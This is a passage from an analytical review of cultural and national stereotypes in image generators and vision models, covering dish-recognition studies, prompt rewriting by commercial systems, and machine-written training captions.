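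Changing the subject of the prompt can help identify stereotypes when there are no real-world figures to compare the pictures with. A pyramid in a picture of Giza is accurate, but a pyramid behind every Egyptian bus stop, dentist and school corridor is a stereotype, because none of those subjects requires one. Changing the prompt's language can help in a similar way. If it puts a Finnish woman in a sari, the sari can't be explained as typical of Finland. A study that uses only the prompt "an Indian person" has no such comparison, so it needs a baseline from another source.

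### Whether the results can be traced to captions

Even a clear stereotype does not show that captions caused it, and the training data is public for only some of the models.

| Study | Models trained on LAION | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | DALL·E |
| Survey in 27 countries | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | DALL·E 2 |
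| *GeoDiv* | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, FLUX.1 |
| Dehdashtian and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 |
| Holtermann and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1, AltDiffusion, Kandinsky 2.1 | Four others, some with little published about their data |
| Malakouti and colleagues | None known | All six |

None of these studies compares its pictures with the training captions. The 27-country survey paper suggested in 2023 that researchers count how often objects and regions occur together in LAION. For *ViSAGe*, this would mean checking how often each of the 385 attributes appears in captions that name each nationality and in the accompanying pictures. Researchers could then test whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 most often draws the attributes that are most frequent in LAION.

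Experiments that change only the prompt come closer to explaining these stereotypes. If translating a prompt into Finnish adds snow, the model must associate Finnish words with snow, regardless of what Finland looks like. Holtermann and colleagues also generated pictures from successive layers of the text encoder in two models, and found that the prompt's language generally had more influence in the later layers. The association therefore seems to form at least partly in the text encoder, before image generation begins.

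Stable Diffusion 2.1 may be the best model for tracing stereotypes to captions. Its text encoder was trained on LAION's captions, unlike the OpenAI encoder in version 1, so researchers can look for the source of an association in the data behind both the text encoder and the image generator.

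## Food in generated pictures and in image recognition

People who grew up eating a dish know what belongs in it and how to serve it, so they can judge a picture of it without national statistics. In *The World Wide Recipe*, Magomere, Ishida and colleagues (2024) collected dishes from people around the world, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and two other image generators to make pictures of some of them, and asked people from six countries to assess the results. Other studies change the person or place around a dish in a picture and test whether a model still recognises the food.

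### How contributors described their dishes

Magomere and colleagues compiled the World Wide Dishes collection from an online form that they circulated in April and May 2024 through social media, WhatsApp groups and mailing lists. The form worked on slow mobile connections, and 62 per cent of contributors used a mobile browser. The 201 contributors submitted 765 different dishes with names in 131 languages, including 512 dishes from Africa, 172 from Asia and 58 from Europe.

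Contributors had to give the local-language name, country and ingredients of a dish from their own national, ethnic or cultural background. They could add the occasion, the utensils and the usual drink. Anyone who uploaded a photograph was also supposed to describe everything in it, as if to someone who couldn't see it.

The form collects some of the information that web captions usually leave out. For example, its entry for eru, a Cameroonian soup of shredded leaves, records that people eat it with their fingers, at lunch or dinner, with water, juice or wine. The entry in World Cuisines, a collection based on Wikipedia and Wikimedia, describes the ingredients but none of these customs.

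Contributors also made finer distinctions than World Cuisines does. Nigerians listed adalu, úkwà and akìdì, three different dishes that all count as pottage. World Cuisines has ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for pottage, which it assigns to many countries. The Wikipedia picture matched to the pottage entry showed potato with truffle.

World Wide Dishes is still selective, because people asked for a dish from their own culture will probably choose a distinctive one over a cheese sandwich, even if they eat the sandwich more often. In Barcelona, tourists wrote about tapas and locals wrote about soup, but the locals might well have named tapas too if asked this question.

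### How local reviewers judged the pictures

The team tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 on 30 dishes from each of six countries. Each prompt named a dish and its country and asked for a photograph of the food ready to eat. The 52 reviewers came from the same six countries and included some of the paper's authors. The last two columns of the table are averages over the three models. "Unappetising" is the share of pictures that reviewers described with words such as "gross", "rotten" or "burnt".

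| Country | Correct dish, DALL·E 2 | Correct dish, DALL·E 3 | Correct dish, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | "Disturbing" | "Unappetising" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 5% | 29% | 10% | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Cameroon | 19% | 15% | 3% | 10.5% | 1.5% |
| Kenya | 23% | 39% | 16% | 8.1% | 0.9% |
| Nigeria | 18% | 16% | 4% | 31.5% | 3.5% |
| South Africa | 32% | 54% | 16% | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| United States | 77% | 83% | 42% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

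All three models drew American dishes correctly far more often than African ones. Stable Diffusion often drew no food at all. Only 42 per cent of its pictures for Algeria showed food, compared with 90 per cent for the United States.

The rates for "disturbing" pictures are harder to compare, because reviewers in different countries seem to have had different standards. Cameroonian reviewers rated the image quality of 99 per cent of Stable Diffusion's pictures as good, while Nigerian and American reviewers did so for only 35 per cent. The same model made all of these pictures, so such a large gap probably has more to do with the reviewers than with the dishes. Nigeria's high rate of disturbing pictures is also based on ratings from just four people.

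The word count shows a smaller gap between Africa and the United States. The American rate for "unappetising" matched South Africa's and was higher than Kenya's. DALL·E 2 had the clearest contrast, with rates of 8.3 per cent for Algeria and 6.4 per cent for Nigeria, compared with 1.0 per cent for the United States. With DALL·E 3, the rate was no higher than 1 per cent for any country.

When the models could not draw an African dish, they tended to produce a generic soup or stew with unrelated vegetables. Sometimes they drew the ingredients instead. A prompt for ila alasepo, a Nigerian okra soup, produced raw okra, and one for mashonza, a South African stew of mopane worms, produced a bowl of worms. Rege and colleagues found similar problems when they prompted newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 and Ideogram 2.0, for banku, the Ghanaian dumpling. Automatic scorers tended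 to overrate the results.

Some failures are unrelated to what a model has learned about food. DALL·E would not generate an image of maharagwe ya nazi, an East African dish of beans in coconut milk, apparently because a safety filter flagged "nazi", the Swahili word for coconut.

### Clay bowls and wooden boards

Reviewers also noticed that the models often showed African dishes in rough clay bowls, whatever the dish. These bowls were more common in the generated images than in the contributors' own photographs. In images for Cameroon, Nigeria and South Africa, the crockery often had "African" patterns that belonged to no particular culture. The patterns for Algeria were more accurate because they resembled traditional North African designs.

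Nearly all the American dishes sat on finished wood, such as a serving board, table or counter. American reviewers did not call this a stereotype, and Magomere and colleagues regard it as neutral. But the wood appeared regardless of the dish, just as the clay did. A wooden board looks like something from a café, whereas a clay bowl can make a country look old-fashioned. Wooden boards are also common in food photography, so they may be the models' default for any dish rather than an association with the United States. Prompts that named no country could have tested this.

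The paper does not report how many dishes came in clay bowls. The team did use LLaVA to identify the material of the crockery, and its most common answer for every continent was "ceramic". This doesn't rule out a stereotype, because LLaVA had to choose between "ceramic" and "clay", and a fired clay bowl is both.

Because the prompts named both the country and the dish, it is also unclear which of them caused the clay bowl to appear. If a model also showed pizza in a clay bowl when the prompt mentioned Nigeria, the country's name would be the cause.

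More recent image generators also add national symbols to pictures of meals. Malakouti and colleagues list recurring exaggerations in pictures of people eating, including headwraps and palm trees for Nigeria, Zulu beadwork and townships for South Africa, wine bottles and Renaissance paintings for Italy, and fast food and suburban houses for the United States.

### Changing the person beside a dish

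Generated pictures show what a model associates with the name of a place or dish. In recognition tests, researchers can change a dish's surroundings to see which parts of the picture a model relies on to identify it.

For their MixCuBe test in *When Tom Eats Kimchi*, Kim, Thu and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of people with food, clothing or festivals from five countries, changing each person's apparent ethnicity. The table shows how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, named the right country for the food.

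| Country of the food | Original pictures | Average after changing the person |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 100% | 99% |
| United Kingdom | 88% | 87% |
| Myanmar | 76% | 60% |
| United States | 70% | 72% |
| Azerbaijan | 33% | 3% |

There were only 33 pictures for each country and ethnicity, and GPT-4o's correct answers for Azerbaijan fell from 11 to about one. Poor editing is unlikely to be the main reason, because it should have affected Korean and British food too. In most of the 11 original pictures it got right, GPT-4o had probably identified the country partly from the person.

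Relying on the person is not always a mistake, because in most photographs the people and the food do come from the same place. Suppose a model has to choose between countries A and B, which are equally likely beforehand. If food and surroundings give independent evidence, then

odds of A over B = [P(food | A) ÷ P(food | B)] × [P(surroundings | A) ÷ P(surroundings | B)]

If a dish is 20 times as common in pictures of country A, and the surroundings are 5 times as common in pictures of country B, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A. If the dish is twice as common in pictures of A, the odds become 5 to 2 in favour of B. A dish with strong links to one country, such as kimchi, can therefore outweigh a person whose appearance suggests another country. Azerbaijan shares many dishes with its neighbours, so its food may provide weaker evidence even to a model that knows it well.

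### Changing the background

In *World in a Frame*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to places. They took pictures of 247 foods from World Wide Dishes, World Cuisines and web searches, and replaced the backgrounds with plain white. They then used an image editor to place each food in front of 50 streets and landmarks from five continents, or next to a second dish. They asked ten models to name the food and the country most closely associated with it.

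| What the picture shows | Correct country | Correct dish |
|---|---|---|
| The dish on white | 26.1% | 17.0% |
| With a second dish | 25.2% | 15.7% |
| With a street or landmark | 12.2% | 8.7% |
| With both | 14.6% | 9.8% |

Adding a background cut average accuracy in identifying countries by more than half. Accuracy also fell for the best models, from 48.7 to 25.0 per cent for GPT-5 and from 45.7 to 28.6 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, adding a dish or background shifted 15 per cent of answers to the country it came from, and another 12 per cent to a different country on the same continent.

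Part of the drop may come from the editing. To fit the food into a street scene, the editor had to redraw it from a different angle, and the study did not test the food in a scene that suggested no particular country. If national associations explained the whole drop, famous landmarks should have misled the models much more than ordinary streets, but accuracy was only slightly lower with landmarks (11.6 per cent) than with streets (12.9 per cent). The models still did best when the food and background came from the same country, and worst when they came from different continents.

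The low overall scores partly reflect errors in the answer key. The key lists edikang ikong, a Nigerian soup, under Germany, and khachapuri, a Georgian bread, under Sudan, so a model could lose points for a correct answer. The same errors apply to images with and without a background, so they should not explain the difference in scores between the two.

With no background to rely on, the models often chose from a few countries that are common in web captions. They tended to assign African and Asian dishes to India or China, and European dishes to the United States.

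Kim, Park and colleagues also collected 100 real photographs, each showing several dishes. The models named the right country 76 per cent of the time when the dishes came from the same culture, 61 per cent when they came from different cultures, and 69 per cent when the models saw each dish alone. This confirms that neighbouring food can mislead models in ordinary photographs, but the team did not use real photographs to test the larger effect of backgrounds.

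Extra training on about 5,000 of the mixed pictures raised one small model's accuracy with backgrounds from 5.7 to 8.6 per cent, and another's from 2.1 to 4.2 per cent. Both were still less accurate than they had been with the dish alone before the training. Telling the models to focus on the food helped less.

### When models know a cuisine by name but not by sight

Newer models do very well on some food tests. In *CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the leading models scored 94 to 97 per cent on multiple-choice questions that match dishes with their pictures, ingredients and recipes. When the models had to say which of four Chinese regional cuisines a pictured dish belonged to, the best score was only 56 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for people.

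Accuracy averaged 78 per cent for Sichuan food, which is often bright red with chilli oil. For the plainer food of Anhui it averaged 19 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Three models did better when given only the dish's name, scoring 67 to 70 per cent. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned where the dishes come from but can't use this when given a picture. However, names may be better clues than pictures, because text about a dish often mentions its region.

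A model's learned associations with a region can also override what is in the picture. In an example from *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026), a model that had to reason before answering identified star anise in a picture, but then gave the wrong answer on the grounds that the spice is uncommon in Middle Eastern cooking.

### What community collections can repair

World Wide Dishes is most useful as a test, as Magomere and colleagues intended. It can reveal mistakes that a test based on Wikipedia would miss, since 462 of its 765 dishes did not match any name in World Cuisines, though some of these may just be spelled differently. Dishes missing from World Cuisines may still have pictures on the web, and nobody appears to have searched LAION for all the names.

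World Wide Dishes is tiny as training data. One picture of each dish would add about one image-caption pair for every three million in the English part of LAION-5B. This could still help with a very rare dish, because Udandarao and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in examples improves performance by roughly the same amount. But the collection has only one contributor's photograph of eru, and none of some other dishes. Training a model on a dish would also make that dish less useful for testing the model.

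The collection also covers countries unevenly, with 88 dishes from Nigeria, 85 from Kenya and 84 from Algeria, but only 6 from Morocco and one each from Senegal and Zambia. The form was in English and spread through the team's contacts and those contacts' networks, so the collection does not represent each country's population.

Enough photographs of African dishes on ordinary plates could weaken the link between African food and clay bowls. They would do little about stereotypes unrelated to food, such as dirt roads and run-down houses.

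## Stereotypes added by prompt rewriting and machine-written captions

Stable Diffusion 1 learned from captions that people had written for web pages, and it generated images directly from the user's prompt. In many newer systems, developers replace most web captions with descriptions written by another model, and a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. Either step can add or remove a stereotype, so word counts from LAION explain less about the images these systems produce.

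### Why systems rewrite prompts

Machine-written captions are one reason for rewriting prompts. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, reports that OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 on 95 per cent machine-written captions, which were long and detailed, and 5 per cent human ones. Image models do poorly with prompts unlike the captions they were trained on, so the team had GPT-4 expand short prompts into detailed ones. On DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, 70 per cent of DALL·E 3's pictures passed an automatic check with the original prompts and 81 per cent with the expanded ones.

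OpenAI also uses prompt rewriting to enforce its rules. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT removes the names of public figures and fills in details when a request is vague. In early trials, most people in the pictures were white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to describe more diverse people. It also noticed a tendency towards a Western point of view, and warned that automatic rewriting could itself be biased.

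These biases need not come from image captions, because language models learn largely from ordinary text. When OLMo-7B completed sentences about people's dinners, it mostly gave bland answers such as "chicken". But a rewriter has to supply visible details for a whole scene, and a country's name may be the only information it has to work from.

### Rewritten prompts for 31 contexts

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, examined the rewritten prompts themselves. As a baseline, they wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday subjects, such as a living room, a lawyer or a party, without naming a place. They also translated each prompt and added a place, for 31 pairings of a language with a country or territory. Switzerland, for example, was paired with German, French and Italian. The baseline prompts and their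 31 variants came to 8,960 prompts in total.

The team sent the prompts to DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. All three return the rewritten prompt to software developers, but ordinary users don't see it. When asked for a person doing sports in Egypt, DALL·E 3's rewriter described a runner beside the Nile with pyramids in the background. For an Australian opposition politician, it added the Sydney Opera House in the background and a koala in the foreground. GPT-Image's rewriter placed a Finnish lawyer on a street of snow-dusted buildings.

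To measure how much a place changes the rewritten prompt, the team turned each prompt into a list of numbers with a sentence encoder and calculated

markedness = 1 − cos(rewritten baseline, rewritten prompt for the context)

The name refers to the habit of not stating the default. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom, between 0.24 and 0.35. Finnish prompts about Finland had the highest, reaching 0.47 with DALL·E 3, and averages for Middle Eastern and North African contexts were nearly as high.

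A system should write different prompts for different places, so a high score is not a fault in itself. Two rewrites of the same prompt would also differ by chance, which probably accounts for part of every score. Language could also contribute. The American and British prompts were in English, like the baseline, but GPT-Image returned about half of its rewritten prompts in other languages, and the team translated them back. But Germany had the next lowest markedness, so language can't explain the whole ranking.

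### A few words for every subject

The second score, for cultural flattening, measures whether a rewriter uses the same few words for a place whatever the subject. The team listed the words that the rewriter had added, removed place names, and looked for words that were common in one context and rare in the others, much as lift does. They then calculated

prevalence = distinctive added words ÷ all different added words

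spread = prompts with at least one of the ten most distinctive words ÷ all prompts

flattening = (prevalence + spread) ÷ 2

Swedish prompts about Finland had the highest score, 0.55 with GPT-Image, and all three Swiss contexts scored above 0.48 in every system. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

| Context | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland (Finnish) | winter, snow, lake, northern, pine | Nordic, snowy, winter, snow, pine | pine, Nordic, snow, birch, lake |
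| Switzerland (German) | Alps, chalet, alpine, snow, lake | Alps, alpine, mountain, snow, chalet | Alps, chalet, snow, alpine, valley |
| Egypt (Arabic) | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert, galabeya (a long robe) | pyramid, palm, Arab, desert, mosque | pyramid, koshary (a rice and lentil dish), palm, feluccas (sailing boats), galabeyas |
| Mexico (Spanish) | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel, picado | picado, papel, talavera (painted pottery), mural, tacos | picado, papel, mariachi, colonial, talavera |
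| United States (English) | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn, picket | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead, candid | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper, oak |

"Papel picado" is decorative cut paper. Urman and colleagues say that Mexico is reduced to sombreros, mariachi bands, cacti and tacos, and that such patterns recur in all three systems. The second claim is only partly true for Mexico, because neither "sombrero" nor "mariachi" is among GPT-Image's ten most distinctive words.

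Any method that looks for distinctive words will find some for every country, so the lists alone do not prove stereotyping. The share of prompts containing at least one of the top ten words is better evidence, because it would be low if the rewriter mentioned snow only for skiing holidays. In the contexts with the most flattening, such as Switzerland and Finland, this share was 77 to 96 per cent. Each word could still be much less common, since ten words that each appeared independently in a fifth of the prompts would put at least one in 89 per cent of them.

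The combined score is harder to interpret. Urman and colleagues say that only high prevalence together with high spread indicates flattening, but the score is a plain average, so a high value for one can offset a low value for the other. In the Swiss and Finnish contexts, only 15 to 22 per cent of the added words were distinctive. A prevalence of 0.18 and a spread of 0.90 average 0.54, while their geometric mean, which penalises imbalance, is 0.40.

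Countries choose some of these images themselves. Swiss raters in *Back to the Communities* recognised the stereotypes in generated pictures as the idealised Switzerland that the country promotes, partly to attract tourists. But Ugandan raters feared that stereotypes of Uganda could harm its tourism industry.

### Original and rewritten prompts in the same image model

A stereotype in a rewritten prompt matters less if the image model would have drawn it from the original prompt anyway. To test whether it would, the team gave both the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to SDXL Lightning (a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL) and Flux 2, two openly available models that don't rewrite prompts. They kept all other settings the same. Another model then described each picture, and the team counted the words in the descriptions.

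This test used only English prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, because the language of a prompt can change the image by itself.

| Word in the description | Flux 2, original prompt | Flux 2, rewritten | SDXL, original prompt | SDXL, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: "jack" (Union Jack) | 11.7% | 39.8% | 1.8% | 17.9% |
| UK: "decker" (double-decker bus) | 5.5% | 16.1% | 1.1% | 12.8% |
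| Australia: "desert" | 0% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| Australia: "opus" | 1.8% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |

"Opus" probably refers to the Sydney Opera House, because software reduced "opera" to its Latin singular. The original prompts also named the country, so the increases come from what the rewriter added. "Suburban" also rose from 1.8 to 12.9 per cent of Flux 2's American pictures, and diners and backyards became distinctive of them. So a country can be close to the rewriter's default and still acquire a stereotype when a prompt names it.

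India was a partial exception. Even with the original prompts, the image models drew distinctively Indian things, including bindis, dhotis (wrapped garments) and curry. Rewriting added others, such as marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (patterns made on the ground with coloured powder). With SDXL, rewriting significantly increased the overall difference between the pictures and the baseline for the other three countries, but not for India. The word "unpaved" appeared in 6.7 per cent of the descriptions for the original Indian prompts and in none for the rewritten ones. Rewriting seems to have replaced one stereotype of India, the dirt road, with more festive ones.

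This experiment is the clearest evidence that rewriting can cause stereotypes, because both sides of the comparison use the same image model. It does not show how DALL·E 3 or Imagen would draw the original prompts. The rewriter was GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model that the team had selected for GPT-Image, and a larger model might rewrite prompts differently.

Depending on the commercial system, an average of 33 to 46 per cent of the most distinctive words in descriptions of its pictures were already among the most distinctive words in the rewritten prompts. The image model may have supplied many of the rest. In the *ViSAGe* study, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew national stereotypes even though it had no prompt rewriter.

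The team later ran a further test on Switzerland to separate the effect of language from that of rewriting. They compared pictures generated from prompts in German, French or Italian, English prompts with "in Switzerland" added, and GPT-Image's rewrites of the English prompts. Changing the language introduced words with little connection to Switzerland, such as "billboard" and "stovetop". Rewriting introduced "fondue" and "lederhosen", the Bavarian garment that a Swiss German rater had objected to in *Back to the Communities*. Nobody has yet separated the rewriter's effect from the image model's for the other 24 contexts, which include Finland, Egypt and Mexico.

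### "Traditional" meals and football clothes

DALL·E 3's prompt rewriter adds the word "traditional" to prompts about some subjects far more often than others. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) used the model to generate two pictures for each of 208 countries, one of a couple cooking at home and one of a group playing football in a park. None of the original prompts contained "traditional", but the rewriter added it to 88 per cent of the cooking prompts and 4 per cent of the football prompts.

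| | Cooking | Football |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompts with the word "traditional" | 184 | 9 |
| Pictures with someone in traditional clothing | 110 | 57 |

In the cooking prompts, the word "traditional" could refer to the food as well as the clothes. One rewritten prompt described a Saudi couple in traditional attire preparing a traditional dish. In the football pictures, at least 48 of the 57 cases of traditional clothing came from prompts without that word. Other additions to the prompts might be responsible, such as an instruction that the players' clothes should reflect "their cultural context". If not, the clothes came from the image model's own associations.

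Players wore clothes unsuitable for football in 17 per cent of the football pictures overall, 52 per cent of those for the Middle East and North Africa, and none of those for North America. The results are more reliable for regions than for individual countries because there was only one picture per country and activity.

### What machine-written captions leave out and put in

Machine captions should reduce some kinds of reporting bias. Betker and colleagues complain that human captions omit details such as the sink in a kitchen or the stop signs along a pavement, and they trained their captioner to describe backgrounds. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that such captions have since become standard for training image generators. Oh, Park and colleagues also released new captions for about 490 million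 images, some of them from LAION.

Place names are a different problem, because a picture of a kitchen rarely shows which country the kitchen is in. A captioning model can leave out the name, copy it from the original text, or guess.

In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) used a captioning model that takes only the image as input to write new captions for the 1.3 billion images in DataComp-1B. The average caption grew from about 10 words to 49, but several of the published examples lost their location. The new caption for a picture from Siesta Key, Florida, described a bustling beach scene, and the one for a railway at Moyie, British Columbia, described a yellow train beside water. The new captions did include text visible in the picture, such as a café's sign, so a place name can survive if it appears on a signpost or in a watermark.

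Older captioning models learned to leave out names. In *CapsFusion*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2023) trace this to training sets such as Conceptual Captions, whose developers replaced specific names with general words. In one example, a caption about a Justin Timberlake concert in Franklin, Tennessee, became one about a pop artist performing "in a city". Yu and colleagues trained models to describe pictures using either the original LAION captions or machine-written ones. In their examples, only the models trained on machine-written captions failed to identify where an event took place.

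Keeping a small share of human captions may limit the loss. When Li and colleagues trained CLIP entirely on their machine captions, it correctly identified 36 per cent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 70 per cent when it was trained on the original captions. Using the original caption one time in ten raised the score from 36 to 58 per cent. ImageNet tests the names of objects and animals, so the figures for place names could be quite different.

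Other developers try to keep names in their captions. *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024) gave the captioner each picture's alt-text and page title as a guide. Yu and colleagues had a language model merge human and machine captions. For its image generator *Z-Image* (2025), Alibaba uses information stored with each picture, and one example caption names West Lake in Hangzhou. Alibaba also trains the generator further on captions expanded by its prompt rewriter, so the generator can learn any associations the rewriter adds.

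Several recent captioners have instructions to recognise famous things:

- For *Lens* (2026), the captioner should name well-known content, with landmarks and "popular dishes" among the examples.
- The captions described in the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) have a separate field for named things, including landmarks, and a second program helps to identify them.
- In *MetaCaptioner* (2025), one part of the system has to make "explicit and precise judgments" about places from visual clues.
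- The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes "knowledge captions", which add background information that may not be visible.

Betker and colleagues found that their captioner often invented or omitted the species of a plant or bird, which made DALL·E 3 unreliable at drawing particular species. GeoCLIP's poor results with photographs of toilets suggest that places could be at least as hard to identify.

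### How dropped and guessed names would affect a stereotype

If a captioner dropped every country name regardless of what was in the picture, the associations between country names and picture content would stay about the same. If a model were trained on the human caption one time in twenty and the machine caption otherwise, the word "Morocco" would appear a twentieth as often, but 5 per cent of the pictures paired with that word would still show a tagine.

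A captioning model that names a country only when it recognises something in the picture would change which subjects become associated with that country. Suppose a corpus has 2,000 pictures of famous Moroccan sights or dishes and 8,000 of ordinary places in Morocco. If the model names Morocco for 60 per cent of the famous subjects and 5 per cent of the ordinary ones, it produces 1,200 and 400 captions that name the country. Famous subjects then make up 75 per cent of the pictures whose captions name Morocco, but only 20 per cent of all the pictures. Tourists have the same effect when they name Barcelona more often than locals do. Machine captions could therefore strengthen a stereotype even when they are accurate and residents took the pictures.

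No study appears to have measured how often machine captions drop, keep or guess place names. Oh and colleagues check captions for eight kinds of claim, including objects, colours and other attributes, lighting and visible text, but do not treat place names as a separate category. Basu and colleagues have already assigned countries to a sample of DataComp-1B's original captions. Applying their method to the machine captions of the same images would show how often those captions drop the country, and whether they keep it more often for beaches and landmarks than for kitchens.
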